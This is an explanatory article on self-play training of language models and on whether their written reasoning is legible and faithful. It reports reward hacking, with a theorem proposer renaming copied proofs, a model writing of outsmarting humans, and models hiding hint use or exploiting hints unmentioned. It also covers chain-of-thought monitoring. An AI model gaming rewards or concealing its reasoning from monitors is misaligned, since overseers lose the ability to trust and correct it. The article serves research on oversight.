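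### Playing games in words

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker. Each model played against itself, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and learned only from who won. After training, the researchers tested the models on eight sets of maths, science and general reasoning questions. For comparison, they trained copies of each starting model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

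| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play gave the best results every time, but the gains were small for the last two models, which had already had more training than the others. Training against fixed opponents also worked less well. When a model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent. With self-play, the model won 51–52% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself, so its opponent remained a challenge.

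### Whole environments and borrowed searches

Each task in Absolute Zero takes one answer. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model write entire training environments as Python programs. Each program sets up a situation, updates it after every action and assigns rewards. The model also writes a hint, then attempts the environment with and without it. Its reward for designing the environment is the score with the hint minus the score without it. An impossible environment scores 0 both times and a trivial one scores 1 both times, so neither earns a design reward.

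A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best alternative, which used a fixed set of environments, on eight tests of maths, science, coding and reasoning. It also gained 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of using software tools.

A different approach leaves self-play to specialised game programs. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained networks similar to MuZero on board games and recorded their searches. A script turned each search into an explanation that compared the chosen move with an alternative and described what would follow. It replayed the moves under the real rules and discarded any record it could not reproduce. A language model then learned from these explanations. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six maths tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in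 games left out of training rose from 15% to 45%.

### When tasks or rewards lose their grounding

In CompassPlay's experiments with theorem proving, the proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved and had to write a new one. The reward compared the new theorem's proof with the original's, so the proposer learned to copy the original and rename its parts. After 75 rounds, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies. The proof checker could not prevent this, because a renamed theorem is still true. Copying fell below 1% with a reward based only on difficulty, and multiplying CompassPlay's reward by a measure of novelty also suppressed it.

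The SPADE paper argues that a model inventing tasks entirely from its own knowledge cannot set challenges beyond that knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors. SPADE therefore supplies its task designer with both documents from a large text collection and a memory of earlier environments. The paper reports that each was important to the results.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, check their tasks with Gurobi, a program that finds the best solution to problems such as planning production at the lowest cost. The proposer writes each problem in words, as equations and as code. It gets no reward unless Gurobi can solve the equations, and less if its own code gives a different answer. It gets more when the constraints interact, and the researchers vary its examples so that it does not keep writing the same small problem. However,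 none of these rewards depends on whether the words match the equations. The solver is given only the words, so it could answer the problem correctly as worded and still lose reward if the equations differ.

Poorly designed rewards can also make written reasoning disappear. In many games, one role has an advantage, such as the first player in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore subtracts each role's average result from every result in that role. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.4 instead of −1. When Liu and colleagues removed this correction, the reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and some replies contained only the move. The average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, whereas with the correction it rose from 40% to 47%.

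### What the models learn

These systems mostly learn ways of solving problems, because something else supplies the rules. Python determines what a program outputs, a game program determines who has won, and Gurobi determines the best solution. SPADE is a partial exception because the model writes the rules of its environments. But the model invents those rules rather than discovering them, unlike the agents that write rulebooks for unfamiliar games.

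Absolute Zero's first kind of task trains a forward model, in the sense that the solver has to predict what a Python program will do. The tests check only the solver's final prediction, so they do not show whether the network tracks the program's variables internally.

In SPIRAL, a language model trained through self-play on games, including poker, also scored higher in maths. The rules of poker cannot explain this gain. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values (averages weighted by probability) in 78% of games but 28% of maths solutions. These figures describe what the model wrote and do not prove that the habits caused its higher scores.

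### Odd passages in Absolute Zero's outputs

Written reasoning is *legible* if a reader can follow it, and *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model could write a clear argument that had no effect on its answer, or work out its answer in a shorthand that no reader understands. Absolute Zero's published examples show why legibility and faithfulness need separate tests.

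The best-known example is what Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". A version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". It was acting as the proposer and had been instructed to create a difficult puzzle, described as an IQ test, for a test subject, so the sentence is weak evidence of a wider goal. Zhao and colleagues still consider such passages a reason for human oversight.

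In another example, the model switches to Chinese midway through an English explanation to note that a loop avoids repeated and reversed pairs. The remark is correct, and a Chinese speaker could read it.

Two other passages are readable but wrong. In one, the model must predict whether a program will find "code" at the start of the word "cookie". It invents a variable value, "codecandide", and writes that the test briefly succeeds, but still gives the correct answer, False. Zhao and colleagues present this passage as an example of the model tracking a program's state. In the other, the model writes a correct program and then checks it by working through examples. It calculates 13 and 0 for two examples whose correct results are 17 and 5, and writes that everything matches.

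The solver's reward depends only on the answer, so training does not penalise such mistakes in the written reasoning if the answer is right. A few selected examples are enough to show that a correct answer is poor evidence that the reasoning above it is sound, but not how common these mistakes are.

### Legibility after reinforcement learning

Broader evidence on legibility comes from models trained with reinforcement learning in general, usually on problems with known answers, and not specifically from self-play. In both kinds of training, the reward usually depends on the result and not on how the model explains it.

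Jose (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in models' reasoning. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes produce illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages made the models considerably less accurate, which suggests that the passages were useful. The drop in accuracy does not show what they meant, since removing text also leaves gaps in the reasoning.

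Sullivan and Koller give other examples. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 found fragments such as "Ear illusions" among the model's notes on writing code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese. When its developers penalised this, its reasoning became more readable but its performance fell.

Sullivan and Koller also offer a mathematical explanation. They measure how far a model has drifted from human language as:

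drift = average over prompts of Σ H(t) ln(H(t) / M(t))

Here, t is a piece of reasoning together with its answer, H(t) is its probability in human language, and M(t) is the probability that the model gives it. They prove that a reward for correct answers alone sets no limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers intact. Training a model to imitate fixed examples does limit drift. In their experiments, drift was greater with reinforcement learning than with imitation when the task required abilities the starting model lacked. Models trained separately on the same data also developed different ways of writing, so one model might not be able to read another's reasoning.

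Their most worrying theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can achieve. However, their definition of drift counts changes to the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is 1.2. If it becomes right 99.99% of the time, its drift rises to 3.0, although its reasoning has not changed.

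Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that the same words then no longer mean the same thing. They also note that the theorem does not establish how much drift a useful level of performance requires. The theorem therefore does not prove that a capable model has to write illegibly.

### Can weaker models use the reasoning?

To check a stronger model, people or cheaper models need to be able to follow its reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well small models could do this, using 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on maths, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models the first part of a stronger model's correct reasoning and asked them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts, and called the small models'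 average accuracy *transfer utility*.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came second to last in transfer utility. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 was fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility, so the paper's abstract overstates the result in saying that the highest-performing models rank lowest. Longer reasoning generally helped the small models more, perhaps because it skipped fewer steps. The ranking stayed similar when the researchers used only the text before the answer first appeared, so the small models were not just copying the answer.

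Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether a piece of reasoning had reached the right answer. In maths, the small models raised fewer false alarms when judging reasoning from models with high transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and precision, the share of flagged cases that were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. In science, no relationship remained after accounting for length, probably because the small models did not know enough to check the facts.

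Natural errors could be much harder to catch than planted ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the small models scored 0.83 at judging GPT-OSS-120B's maths when the errors were planted, but only 0.47 when the errors were GPT-OSS-120B's own. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. The study did not test whether the reasoning was faithful, and it included no human readers. Text that helps a small model may not be easy for a person to follow.

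### Measuring faithfulness with planted hints

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. If a model changes its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs.

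The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Young summarises earlier tests of the same kind by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

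These rates are approximate. When Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same cases, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger, but small differences between models mean little.

A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' full reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But they may just be leaving it out, since final answers omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss a lot. Makers of proprietary models often provide only summaries of the reasoning, so outsiders may not be able to check the rest.

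The hint test checks for one known influence, and a model that mentions it may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tested more directly whether Claude models relied on their written reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that text. In their experiments, the models relied on written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. Reasoning can also go wrong before the model writes it down, much as Leela can work out a winning line internally and then choose another move.

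### Why the text is still useful

A person monitoring a model may not need a complete account of its computation. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning can reveal dangerous behaviour even if it leaves out other influences. In a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, Cornish and Rogers found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its reasoning was therefore useful for detecting harmful hints, even though it was a poor general account of what influenced the model.

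Other evidence counts against relying on such warnings. When Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is especially relevant to self-play, where a model may find a flaw in the program that checks its answers.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives another reason to read a model's written reasoning. A model that cannot easily control what it writes there should find it harder to hide a plan from a monitor. OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring alongside behavioural tests and reviews of the code its agents write.

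Written reasoning is most useful when it can be checked against something else. A reader who doubts Absolute Zero's explanation of a program can run the program, and a reader who doubts a claim about what follows a move in a game can play the move. Lyu and colleagues, also cited by Young, build this check into their method. Their system translates a question into a program and runs it to get the answer, so a person can read the steps that produced the answer. The translation can still be wrong, and the method does not work for open-ended questions that a program cannot express.
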